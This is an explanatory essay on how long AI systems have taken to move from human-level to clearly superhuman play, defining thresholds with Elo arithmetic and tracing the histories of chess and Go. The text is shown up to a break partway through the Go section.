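# How long AI has taken to go from human parity to clearly superhuman performance

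## What counts as human parity, and what counts as clearly superhuman

Human parity means performing as well as people on a stated task. Computer programs have reached it in many fields, including chess, Go and sorting photographs by what they show. In some of these fields, programs kept improving until the best living person had almost no chance against them. The time between these two levels has varied a great deal from field to field. It matters because, if AI went through the same two levels in general ability, this would be the time people had to notice and respond.

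In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Katja Grace (2015) asked how long AI would take to go from normal human ability to Einstein's. Grace wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, and the group later tried to answer the question one field at a time. Any answer depends on which humans set the "human level" and how large a lead counts as "superhuman".

### Which humans

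Human parity has meant matching the average adult, a trained practitioner, the best individual or a panel of experts. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes a score for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as broadly able as a person), uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes giving the same tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the share of the sample that the AI beats. Its highest mark is the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring the AI to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They add that no practical sample will capture everything people can do (a thousand representative adults, for example, will probably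 not include a chess grandmaster).

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), sets out an earlier scheme from the same company that compares AI systems with skilled adults instead. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the levels: a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scheme classifies AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a "Virtuoso", whereas AI Impacts calls it superhuman.

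Researchers who want to compare AI with the best individual usually have to use the best of a few people. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 people with experience at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had at least two of them attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the expert baseline. These recruits were strong, but the better of two people picked at random from a profession is, on average, only at about its 67th percentile, so a "best human" chosen this way can be well below the top of a field.

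Panels are common in medicine, where nobody ranks individual doctors. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, an AI Impacts page by Johnson, uses the average of 14 ophthalmologists as expert level for diagnosing this eye disease from photographs. The studies behind that average graded each doctor against the pooled opinion of several experts. On average, the doctors caught 82% of the diseased eyes and correctly cleared 95% of the healthy ones, so the panel was a higher standard than its typical member.

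The choice of starting point can change the measured time from decades to months. In the Go record in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the time to the final victory is twenty years if counted from when programs still played worse than children under a heavy handicap, and six months if counted from when no program had yet beaten a professional in a fair game. The television quiz *Jeopardy!* is similar. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, AI took two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level to beating the world's best player in 2011, and the group guessed that it took at least a decade from beginner level.

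### Four dates and two intervals

To compare fields, one needs the same dates from each.

| Date | In games | In other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Competent-human level | Plays evenly with a typical trained player | Equals a typical trained practitioner |
| Top-human level | Plays evenly with the best living player | Equals the best individuals, or an expert panel where no individual ranking exists |
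| Clearly superhuman | The best human could expect to score under about 10% | Leads the best humans by a margin that new tests and real use do not erase |
| Superior in deployment | Keeps its lead in open play under the full rules, against opponents who hunt for weaknesses | Gets better results than people on real cases with real consequences |

The crossing time is how long AI takes to go from competent-human to top-human level. During this period, AI is good enough to be useful, but people can still beat it. The parity gap is how long AI then takes to go from top-human level to clearly superhuman performance. It bears most directly on how much warning we would have once AI matched the best humans. A field can have a long crossing time and a short parity gap, or the reverse. Writers who give a single number for "crossing the human range" may mean either period or the sum of both.

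The deployment date does not have to come last, and it may never come, because a system can lead on a benchmark (a fixed test set with a scoring rule) and still do worse than people at the job the benchmark is meant to represent. Burnell and colleagues say that the cognitive tests they propose are no substitute for trying a system on the actual work.

The record often lacks one of the dates. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts, found that developers had tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs. Nobody measured when a program could first match an ordinary player, so the start of the crossing time for poker is partly guesswork.

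### How large a lead

Chess has a scale that turns skill into predictions. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Every 400 points of lead multiply the odds by ten. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the international chess federation, gives this formula as a close approximation to the federation's official tables. The last column below follows from the formula if one assumes no draws.

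| Rating lead | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score | Weaker player's chance of winning a six-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 43% | 22% |
| 100 | 64% | 36% | 13% |
| 382 | 90% | 10% | 0.13% |
| 400 | 91% | 9% | 0.09% |

A program with a 50-point rating lead is better than its opponent but would still lose more than one short match in five, so observers could reasonably disagree about which side was stronger. If the weaker side scores only 10% of the points on average, for example with two draws and eight losses in ten games, it wins about one six-game match in 800. That leaves no reasonable doubt about which side is stronger, which is a reason to set the threshold for "clearly superhuman" at about 10%.

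The 10% cut-off is a convention. In the current table from FIDE (2023), which differs slightly from the formula, a 10% score corresponds to a rating deficit of 366 points. A 20% cut-off would require a deficit of only 240 points, and a 5% cut-off would require 470. Where ratings climb slowly, the choice of cut-off alone can move the date at which AI counts as clearly superhuman by years.

Real games are also slightly closer than the tables predict. In *The Elo rating system* (2011), the statistician Jeff Sonas compared the tables with 1.54 million rated games from 2007 to 2010. In the 836 games with a difference of exactly 400 points, the favourites scored 88.2%, while the official table predicts 92%. Across all the games, a lead had the effect that the table predicts for a lead about five-sixths as large. With that correction, a machine would need a lead of about 440 points before its opponent's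 score fell to 10%.

The 10% threshold doesn't work for games where a careful player can nearly always draw. In English draughts, for example, perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so even a flawless program might never keep a cautious champion's score below 10%. For such games, whether a human ever wins is better evidence.

### Tasks without an opponent

Tasks such as reading X-rays or labelling photographs are scored by error rate, and a difference in error rates cannot be converted into a chance of winning. Error rates also cannot fall below zero, so if experts are right 95% of the time, a perfect system can lead them by only five percentage points. Mistakes in the answer key shrink the measured lead further. If the answer key is the pooled opinion of a panel of experts, a system can score higher than each individual expert but never higher than the panel, even if it is right where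 the panel is wrong.

A small lead over humans is weak evidence of superhuman performance. One of the best-known claims of superhuman vision comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compares a program with a 4.5% error rate to the better of two trained annotators, who mislabelled 5.1% of 1,500 test images. With that many images, the sampling error is almost 0.6 percentage points, about as large as the program's lead. Rick Korzekwa, who wrote the page, concedes that sorting ImageNet pictures is not a popular activity and that nobody knows what a really talented and practised person would score.

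Outside games, a system counts as clearly superhuman when it stays ahead of the best available people on new test items, on data from other places, and in ordinary use. This standard is less exact than a rating difference and usually gives a range of years instead of a single date, but it rules out the most common false positive, a system that has learned the quirks of one test.

### AI Impacts' dates

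The largest attempt to measure these intervals is a set of pages AI Impacts (2020) published, mostly in October 2020. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* quotes the project's starting prompt, which was to find skills in which machines had passed humans and see how long they took to go "from the worst performance to average human skill", and from there to superhuman skill. For each task, the researchers chose a measure, set a beginner mark and a high human mark on it, searched for the first program to reach each mark, and calculated the time between the two. They covered chess, Go, English draughts, the video game StarCraft, ImageNet and diabetic retinopathy.

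Their times from beginner to "superhuman" range from three years for ImageNet to about fifty for chess, with Go at more than thirty. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives about 38 years, from around 1956 to 1994, and another 13 until programs could play perfectly. Some of the figures are rough. Johnson writes that AI took about ten years to pass expert level in diabetic retinopathy, yet dates the first algorithm to 1996 and the one that matched eight ophthalmologists to late 2016.

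AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses "superhuman" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. It calls the program Rybka superhuman because its rating of 2902 passed the highest human rating of the time, Garry Kasparov's 2851. A 51-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 57%. The two ratings also came from different pools of players, since Rybka's came from a Swedish list that ranks programs by their games against one another.

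For Go, the bar was just as low and the reasoning less direct. A new version of AlphaGo had beaten an older one in 89 games out of 100. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) argued that if the older version could win more than 11% of its games against the world's top-ranked player, the new one would win more than half. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses an even looser standard. Its table puts "superhuman" play in 2018, but its evidence is a win over one strong professional, seemingly 13th in that year's standings, and its text claims only "a broadly high professional level".

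By the definitions in the table of dates, AI Impacts' "superhuman" means top-human level at most. Its headline figures are long crossing times that start from beginner level, and none of them is a parity gap. AI Impacts' pages record how long progress continued past the best human, but they define no threshold beyond that point, so one has to work out separately when the lead became overwhelming.

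### Taking the humans away

Instead of comparing scores, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asks what would happen to a whole sector's output if the people in it vanished (*Six milestones for AI automation*, 2026). Today, output would fall to nothing in every sector. In farming, for example, tractors and harvesters still need people. Cotra defines three milestones from this starting point.

- **Adequacy:** machines can produce something without people, however slowly and badly.
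- **Parity:** removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people would.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would raise productivity.

Cotra uses chess as the model for supremacy. A human working with a chess program can still draw against another program by accepting every move their own program suggests, but then the human adds cost without improving the play.

Cotra's "parity" differs from human parity on a task. It compares all the AI labour in a sector with all the human labour, and when a sector first reaches parity, people will probably still be better at many important parts of the work. Supremacy is a strict version of superiority in deployment. It depends on the price of the work as well as its quality, so a system that beats every expert on a test still falls short of supremacy if it is worth paying a person to check its output.

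The drawback is that nobody removes the human staff to test whether AI can manage without them. Cotra expects adequacy to be hard to spot, because no company would hand its research to AI as soon as the AI could barely manage it. The milestones are most useful as a check on benchmark claims. If a hospital or a software firm would lose most of its output without its staff, AI cannot yet replace them, even if it scores highly on benchmarks.

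### The objection that "superhuman" is too vague

Some critics would drop the word "superhuman". They say its meaning is clear in chess, where programs beat everyone and ratings show by how much, but that elsewhere it reduces several questions to a yes or no. A system may beat most specialists but lose to the best one, match people only at a thousand times what they would charge, or excel at one part of a job and fail at the next.

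Much published evidence supports the critics. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 113 human baselines from tests of large AI models and found shortcomings in how researchers collected them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, warns that small samples give noisy baselines and that outsiders cannot interpret a comparison with "experts" without knowing what kind of expert took part.

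These are good reasons to distrust an unqualified claim of superhuman performance, including many that companies have made, but they are weaker reasons to give up on dates. "Superhuman at radiology" is too vague to check, but we can check whether a system was more accurate than the average of eight named specialists on a particular set of scans, and whether its lead held in another hospital. Replacing the single label "superhuman" with four dates lets us record that a field has reached some and not others, as is true of most fields outside games. Cost belongs with the deployment date, because a system that is too expensive to use is never deployed.

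The objection still largely holds for general ability. AI Impacts acknowledges that no measure of performance is meaningful across the whole space of possible minds, and that talk of a scale from animals through people to superhuman intelligence relies on intuition. Researchers can identify the best people at a single task and test a machine against them, but so far they can assess intelligence as a whole only through a collection of such tasks, or a test like Cotra's of what the economy would lose without people.

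## Chess

Chess has the longest record of AI overtaking people. It is also the best measured, because players and programs both have Elo ratings. Programs took about forty years to go from beginner level to parity with the world champion. They took roughly another ten to become so strong that the best human could expect to score under 10%, though the ten-year figure depends a good deal on which events are chosen as the start and end.

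### From beginner to world champion

The Bernstein program, from around 1957, was the first that could play a complete game. AI Impacts puts it at about 800 Elo, a beginner's level. That number comes from a graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to give no source for it. A second unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 Elo in about 1950, before any complete program existed, so the starting date is approximate.

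In 1967 Mac Hack VI, written by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, became the first program to win a game in a human tournament. It examined ten positions per second. By the end of 1968 it had a US rating of 1529, close to the US federation's average of about 1500, so 1968 is a reasonable date for when programs reached the level of a competent human. Northwestern University's Chess 4.5 beat an expert (a player rated above 2000) while winning the 1977 Minnesota Open, and its successor was rated 2040 a year later. In 1978 the Scottish master David Levy won a match 3½–1½, and with it his 1968 bet that no program would beat him within ten years.

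Programs first beat grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess, in 1988. HiTech won a short match against Arnold Denker, a veteran whose rating had fallen to 2300, and Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen in a tournament where it tied for first place. But grandmasters in general were still stronger than programs. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat Deep Thought 2–0 in 1989, and the human team outscored the programs in all six Harvard Cup events between 1989 and 1995, winning the last 23½–12½.

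IBM hired Deep Thought's developers and built Deep Blue, a supercomputer with chips designed for chess. In February 1996 it won the first game of a six-game match against Kasparov, who then won three and drew two to take the match 4–2. An upgraded version won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½.

If chess programs reached the level of the best humans in 1997, they did so about 29 years after Mac Hack and 19 years after the first expert-level program.

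### Why one match did not settle it

Deep Blue scored 58% in the 1997 rematch, which corresponds to a rating lead of 58 points, but six games are far too few to measure a lead of that size. If two exactly equal players draw half their games, as Kasparov and Deep Blue did, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. A machine no better than Kasparov would therefore often win such a match, and a slightly weaker one sometimes would.

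The conditions also favoured the machine. IBM's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games, while Kasparov had no access to Deep Blue's recent ones, and the rules let the developers modify the program between games. The match was level after five games, and Kasparov lost the sixth after an early blunder. IBM refused another rematch and dismantled the machine. Over the two matches, Kasparov scored 6½ points to Deep Blue's 5½.

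Deep Blue never played enough games to earn a reliable rating, and AI Impacts does not treat the match as proof that it was the stronger player. The match is reasonable evidence, though, that the best machine and the best human were by then about even.

### The disputed decade

Computers and the best human players stayed about even for some years. The table lists the main matches at normal tournament speed or close to it, along with two team events in Bilbao.

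| Date | Human side | Machine side | Score (human–machine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| October 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| January 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| October 2004 | Three grandmasters | Hydra, Fritz, Deep Junior | 3½–8½ |
| June 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ |
| November 2005 | Three former FIDE champions | Hydra, Fritz, Junior | 4–8 |
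| November–December 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, had much better terms in his 2002 match against Fritz than Kasparov had in 1997. The developers froze the program before the match and gave him a copy to practise with for several months. If a game went past 56 moves, he could stop for the night and analyse the position with his copy. He won two of the first three games with "anti-computer" play, aiming for quiet positions where the advantage lay too far ahead for the program to calculate. He then lost one game through a blunder and another by resigning a position he could probably have drawn, according to later analysis.

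Kasparov and Deep Junior won one game each and drew the other four. In the last game Kasparov offered a draw from a decent position, and said afterwards that he had feared making a mistake. He had good reason to, since in several of these matches the humans lost points through tiredness and oversights, which don't affect a program.

Adams was ranked seventh in the world when he lost to Hydra, a machine with 64 processors and custom hardware. He scored half a point from six games, or 8%. No player of Kasparov's or Kramnik's standing had scored so low against a machine before, though critics said Adams had prepared badly. In Bilbao that November, Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in the last known win by a human over a top program under normal tournament conditions.

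Kramnik drew four of his six games in 2006, so his 4–2 loss looks closer than the Hydra result. In the second game he overlooked a checkmate in one move from an even position. If he had drawn that game, the match would have been tied going into the sixth. Instead he needed a win, so he chose a sharp opening and lost. Despite the closer score, nobody organised another major match on equal terms.

The totals from the table measure the lead without relying on any rating list. From 1997 to 2003, the machines took 12½ of 24 points (52%) from Kasparov and Kramnik. From 2004 to 2006, they took 26 of 36 (72%) from a somewhat weaker group of opponents, which corresponds to a lead of about 170 rating points. By 2006 the best programs were plainly better than the best people, but people still scored over a quarter of the points, well above the 10% line.

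### What the ratings show

There are no later matches to use as evidence, so the later dates have to come from ratings. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) list, Rybka narrowly passed Kasparov's best rating of 2851 in 2006. By July 2020, Stockfish 11 led the list at 3558, according to AI Impacts. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, reached in May 2014.

Rybka's lead was only about as large as Deep Blue's winning margin in 1997. Stockfish's lead over Carlsen's peak is 676 points, and the Elo formula gives

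human's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(676/400)) = 1 / (1 + 49) = 2%

or about four draws and 96 losses in a hundred games.

Both leads depend on games between engines, and the full list in *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) shows how long the chain of ratings back to human opponents is. Stockfish 11's rating of 3558 comes from 330 games against programs with an average rating of 3354. Those programs were rated against weaker ones, and so on back to programs of the 1980s and 1990s that had played people, so an error at any step carries into the ratings above it.

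The association tied its scale to human ratings early on. The Chessprogramming wiki records seven corrections between 1985 and 2000, all downward, and none after that. The last one lowered every computer's rating by 100 points because the top computers' ratings looked too high compared with humans'. Another 100-point cut in 2006 would have put Rybka 49 points below Kasparov's peak rating.

The scale may also stretch the differences between programs. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that programs are all strong in short-range tactics and weak in long-range strategy. A program with slightly better tactics therefore beats its rivals consistently, but the improvement matters less against humans, who win and lose for other reasons. On this view, the list rated the top programs too high and the bottom ones too low. A contributor to the forum thread *Vintage .... Rating List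 Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)* (2020) estimated the stretch at about 1.5 times between 2600 and 3500 on a different engine list. If that held for the Swedish list too, Stockfish 11 would be rated about 3240 on a human scale, and Carlsen at his peak could have expected to score 11% against it.

I would not put much weight on that particular number, which is one person's estimate.

It also fits poorly with Nakamura's result in 2020, described below. But it shows how much the calculation depends on an assumption that nobody has tested with enough games between people and modern engines.

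### Dating the lead

On the published list, the expected human score against the top program fell below 10% in 2008. ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* gives Deep Rybka 3 a rating of 3238 on 26 September of that year, 387 points above Kasparov's peak, which implies an expected human score of 9.7%. Requiring a 400-point lead, just 13 points more, moves the date to 2014, when Komodo 7 reached 3295 against Carlsen's 2882. The top rating hardly moved for five years in between, partly because the association kept testing on the same model of computer.

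| Start of the parity gap | To 2008 (10% line) | To 2014 (400 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997, Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 11 years | 17 years |
| 2002, Deep Fritz draws with Kramnik | 6 years | 12 years |
| 2006, Rybka's rating passes Kasparov's | 2 years | 8 years |

The last row is the least useful, because by 2006 machines had been playing evenly with the best people for years. The first row mixes two kinds of hardware. Deep Blue was a supercomputer, while the Swedish list tests programs on home computers, and its top program was rated only 2418 at the end of 1997. Ordinary computers went from an even match with Kramnik in 2002 to the 10% line in 2008, and special-purpose machines went from Deep Blue in 1997 to Hydra's lopsided win in 2005. This suggests a gap of six to eight years for a given class of machine, and about a decade for AI as a whole.

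The 2008 date is uncertain. By the time of Sandin and Haworth's list, further games had lowered Deep Rybka 3's rating to 3194 on the same hardware, which would give Kasparov at his peak an expected score of 12% against it.

### Where the strength came from

A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the position at the end of each line, and works backwards on the assumption that each side will choose its best move. Its strength depends on how far ahead it looks and how well it scores positions. Looking further takes much more computation, since a typical position has around 35 legal moves and every extra step multiplies the number of lines. Programmers reduced the computation with alpha-beta search, which skips any line that cannot change the choice of move, and with rules for searching forcing lines more deeply than quiet ones.

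Faster hardware could account for most of the progress until 1997. Chess 4.5 examined fewer than 1,500 positions per second in 1976 and Deep Blue examined 200 million, about 17 doublings. Grace gives a gain of 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling, so the extra speed would be worth roughly 500 to 1,000 points. Kasparov was rated about 800 points above expert level.

After that, better software contributed more than faster hardware. The Deep Fritz that beat Kramnik in 2006 examined eight million positions per second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second. The Swedish list allows a cleaner comparison because the association tested many programs on the same computer. In Sandin and Haworth's list, Chess Tiger 14, the leader in 2001, is rated 2716 on a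 1.2 GHz Athlon, and Deep Rybka 3 is rated 3072 on the same machine, a gain of 356 points from software alone. Moving Deep Rybka 3 to the newer four-core machine added another 122 points. About three-quarters of the gain between 2001 and 2008 came from better software.

Programmers of traditional chess programs wrote the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position, by hand. They included terms for features such as pawn structure and king safety, and tuned the weights. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned its evaluation by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest traditional programs. Stockfish continued to improve with a handwritten evaluation, and its developers estimated that version 11 was 150 rating points stronger than the version that lost. In August 2020 they added a small neural network designed so that each move requires only a partial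 recalculation, which lets it run inside a fast search on an ordinary processor. They removed the handwritten evaluation in version 16.1.

Neural networks made engines better at evaluating long-term advantages, where Kramnik had once outplayed them. But they arrived about a decade after engines crossed the 10% line, so they did not affect how long engines took to go from parity to clearly superhuman play.

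Engines have continued to improve since. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, became the first engine to pass 3600 on the Swedish list when it entered at 3610 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). The association closed the list at the end of that year. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over its predecessor, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 more. Carlsen still led the human list in May 2026 with a rating of 2840, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026).

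The gap between Carlsen's rating and the newest engine ratings depends on which rating list is used. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), from another group of testers, gives ratings for two variants that shuffle the pieces at the start. Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 in one and 3829 in the other. These ratings differ by 264 points because each list has its own scale, and neither scale has a fixed relation to Carlsen's rating.

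### When did the human stop adding anything?

Another way to date the end of human competitiveness is by when a person with an engine stopped being better than the engine alone. Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which people play with the help of engines, in 1998. Freestyle events, which began in 2004, allowed any combination of people and programs.

At first, people improved the play of chess programs a great deal. In 2005, two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament against a field that included grandmasters with engines. Kasparov later wrote that Hydra alone was no match for a strong player with a laptop. Hydra beat Adams 5½–½ in 2005, so people could still improve a machine's play when they could no longer compete with it. They could compare the suggestions of several programs, notice when one had evaluated a quiet position wrongly, and decide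 where to search further.

This period has no clear end date. Nearly all games between leading correspondence players, who may use engines and have days for each move, now end in draws. This is weak evidence that people add little to the engines' play, since otherwise the better analysts would be expected to win more often. But chess between near-perfect players may simply be a draw, in which case a small human contribution would not show in the results. At most, one can say that the human contribution probably became negligible during the 2010s, well over a decade after Deep Blue's win.

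### Giving away a piece

Odds matches, in which the stronger side starts with less material, directly test how far chess engines are ahead of people, and show how much that lead has grown since equal games stopped being interesting. In 2008 the grandmaster Vadim Milov, ranked 28th in the world, narrowly won a set of games in which the engine Rybka gave up either a pawn and the first move, or a rook for a lesser piece. In November 2020 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, played eight 15-minute games against the engine Komodo, starting each two pawns ahead. He lost five and drew three. A knight was still too large a handicap for Komodo that year, when the grandmaster David Smerdon beat it 5–1 with that advantage.

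That changed when Leela's developers trained networks specifically for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had an extra knight and 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds per move. Awonder Liang, a stronger grandmaster, won one game, drew seven and lost six at the same odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, Nakamura lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9½–4½ with an extra rook, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

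People do much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which players with an average rating of 2166 had an extra rook and 90 minutes each. Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five, a performance rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in blitz games against top-50 grandmasters at the same odds. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds programs, estimates that at this speed an evenly matched opponent would be rated about 2400 with an extra rook and 2600 with an extra knight. Carlsen would therefore be a clear favourite with an extra knight in a slow game.

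In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won 20–14.

The jump from Smerdon's easy win in 2020 to these results is much larger than the rise in engine ratings over the same years. An ordinary engine chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply correctly, so in a lost position it rates most moves as about equally bad. The odds networks keep the position complicated and avoid exchanges, which gives a human opponent more chances to make mistakes. In the Jerusalem games, nobody beat Leela while scoring below 97% for accuracy, even with an extra rook. Part of the machine's lead over people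 therefore came from skills that games between engines had never measured.

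## Go

Go programs took almost fifty years to reach the level of the best human players, and then about ten months to become clearly stronger. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu for a complete beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even game measures the difference in strength.

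### From beginner to strong amateur

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. A 1983 article put the best programs at about 20 kyu, the level of a novice, and programs on one internet server still ranked between 20 and 15 kyu in 2003. Go Intellect, which won the 1994 computer championship, lost all three games against young players despite receiving a 15-stone handicap. In 1998 very strong players could beat a program after giving it a handicap of 25 to 30 stones.

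The search method that worked in chess failed in Go for two reasons. A Go player can choose from up to 361 points, compared with about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position, so looking ahead takes far more computation. Programmers also had no good formula for scoring a position. Counting the pieces gives a rough score in chess, but a Go stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may not become clear until many moves later. Programmers instead relied on rules taken from human play, and the resulting programs gained almost nothing from faster computers.

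In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom got around the scoring problem with Monte Carlo tree search. The program judges a position by playing many quick random games from it to the end and counting how often each side wins. It then spends more of its time on the moves that have done well. Nobody has to define a good position, and a faster computer can play more random games. By 2009 such programs held low dan ranks on the KGS server. Zen reached 5 dan there in 2011, and Coulom's program Crazy Stone reached 5 dan in January 2012 and 6 dan in March 2014.

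Professionals were still much stronger. MogoTW beat the professional Catalin Taranu in 2010 with a seven-stone handicap, and Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, with four stones in 2012. Four years later, Zen still had three stones when it beat another 9-dan professional, Kobayashi Koichi. That game took place eight days after AlphaGo finished its match with Lee Sedol.

### AlphaGo's matches and ratings

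In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo won 5–0 against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016 AlphaGo won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. A new version, playing online under the name Master, won 60 games in a row against professionals between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

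In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. DeepMind's paper in *Nature* gives an Elo rating for each version.

| Version | First results | Elo rating | Gain over previous version | Hardware used to play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
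| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 48 Google AI chips |
| AlphaGo Master | December 2016 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 4 Google AI chips |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 4 Google AI chips |

AlphaGo's rating rose by 2,041 points in two years. By comparison, the rating of the best chess program on the Swedish list rose by about 650 points between 2006 and 2020. Most of AlphaGo's gain came between the Lee match and the Master games, when its rating rose by 1,119 points in under ten months. Under the Elo formula, the older version would be expected to win about one game in 630 against the newer one. Larger machines during play cannot explain the rise, since Master and Zero ran on fewer chips and used much less power than the earlier versions.

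### How the networks and the search fit together

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search but guided it with two neural networks (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*).

1. The policy network took the current position and gave each legal move a probability. DeepMind had trained it to predict the moves of strong human players.
2. The tree search tried out the moves with high probabilities and mostly ignored the rest, which made the tree much narrower.
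3. When the search reached a new position, the value network estimated which side would win. DeepMind had trained this network on positions from self-play games, in which a system plays against copies of itself, together with the final result of each game. A second policy network, which DeepMind had improved through self-play, played those games, but the search itself worked better with the one trained only on human moves. AlphaGo averaged the estimate with the result of one fast game played out from the same position.
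4. The search used these scores to update its view of the earlier moves, and spent more time on the ones that looked best.
5. After many repetitions, AlphaGo played the move that the search had explored most.

The value network made the search tree shallower because it could give useful scores to positions well before the end of the game. Each score estimated the chance of winning, regardless of the margin. A program built this way gives up points whenever that makes a win more likely, so Ke Jie's half-point loss in his first game is poor evidence that the game was close.

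AlphaGo Zero used a single network to suggest moves and predict the winner, and it did not play out fast games to evaluate positions. Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe its training as a loop in *AlphaGo Zero*. The network started with random settings and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. The tree search used the network to choose moves for both sides until the game ended. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the search's moves and the game's winner. The improved network went back into the search, which then played better games, and the loop repeated. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days.

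The loop works because a search looks further ahead than the network alone, so it usually finds better moves. Each round of training gives the network a slightly stronger player to imitate. A network that only imitates people has a fixed target, and a search guided by it will rarely examine a good move that people don't play. A version that DeepMind trained on human games for comparison learned faster at first but ended up weaker.

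In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), computer scientist Satinder Singh took the result as a sign that AI trained by reinforcement learning (learning from the results of its own actions) can do much better than AI that relies on human expertise. The ratings only partly support this. Master, which learned from human games and then improved through self-play, was already far ahead of every human. Zero was rated 327 points higher, so leaving out the human games did produce a stronger program, but AI had already gone from parity to clearly superhuman play by then.

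### How long the parity gap lasted

The Lee match is good evidence that AlphaGo had reached the level of top humans. It is weaker evidence that AlphaGo was better than all of them, because a program as strong as Lee would have a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five, and Ke Jie ranked above Lee. According to *truth from zero* (2017), a post on a computer science blog, Zero's rating was over 1,500 points above the best human players'. Assuming the gap was less than 1,600 points, the best human was at about 3,600 to 3,700 on the same scale. On that estimate, AlphaGo Fan was about 500 points below the best human in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee was 50 to 150 points above five months later.

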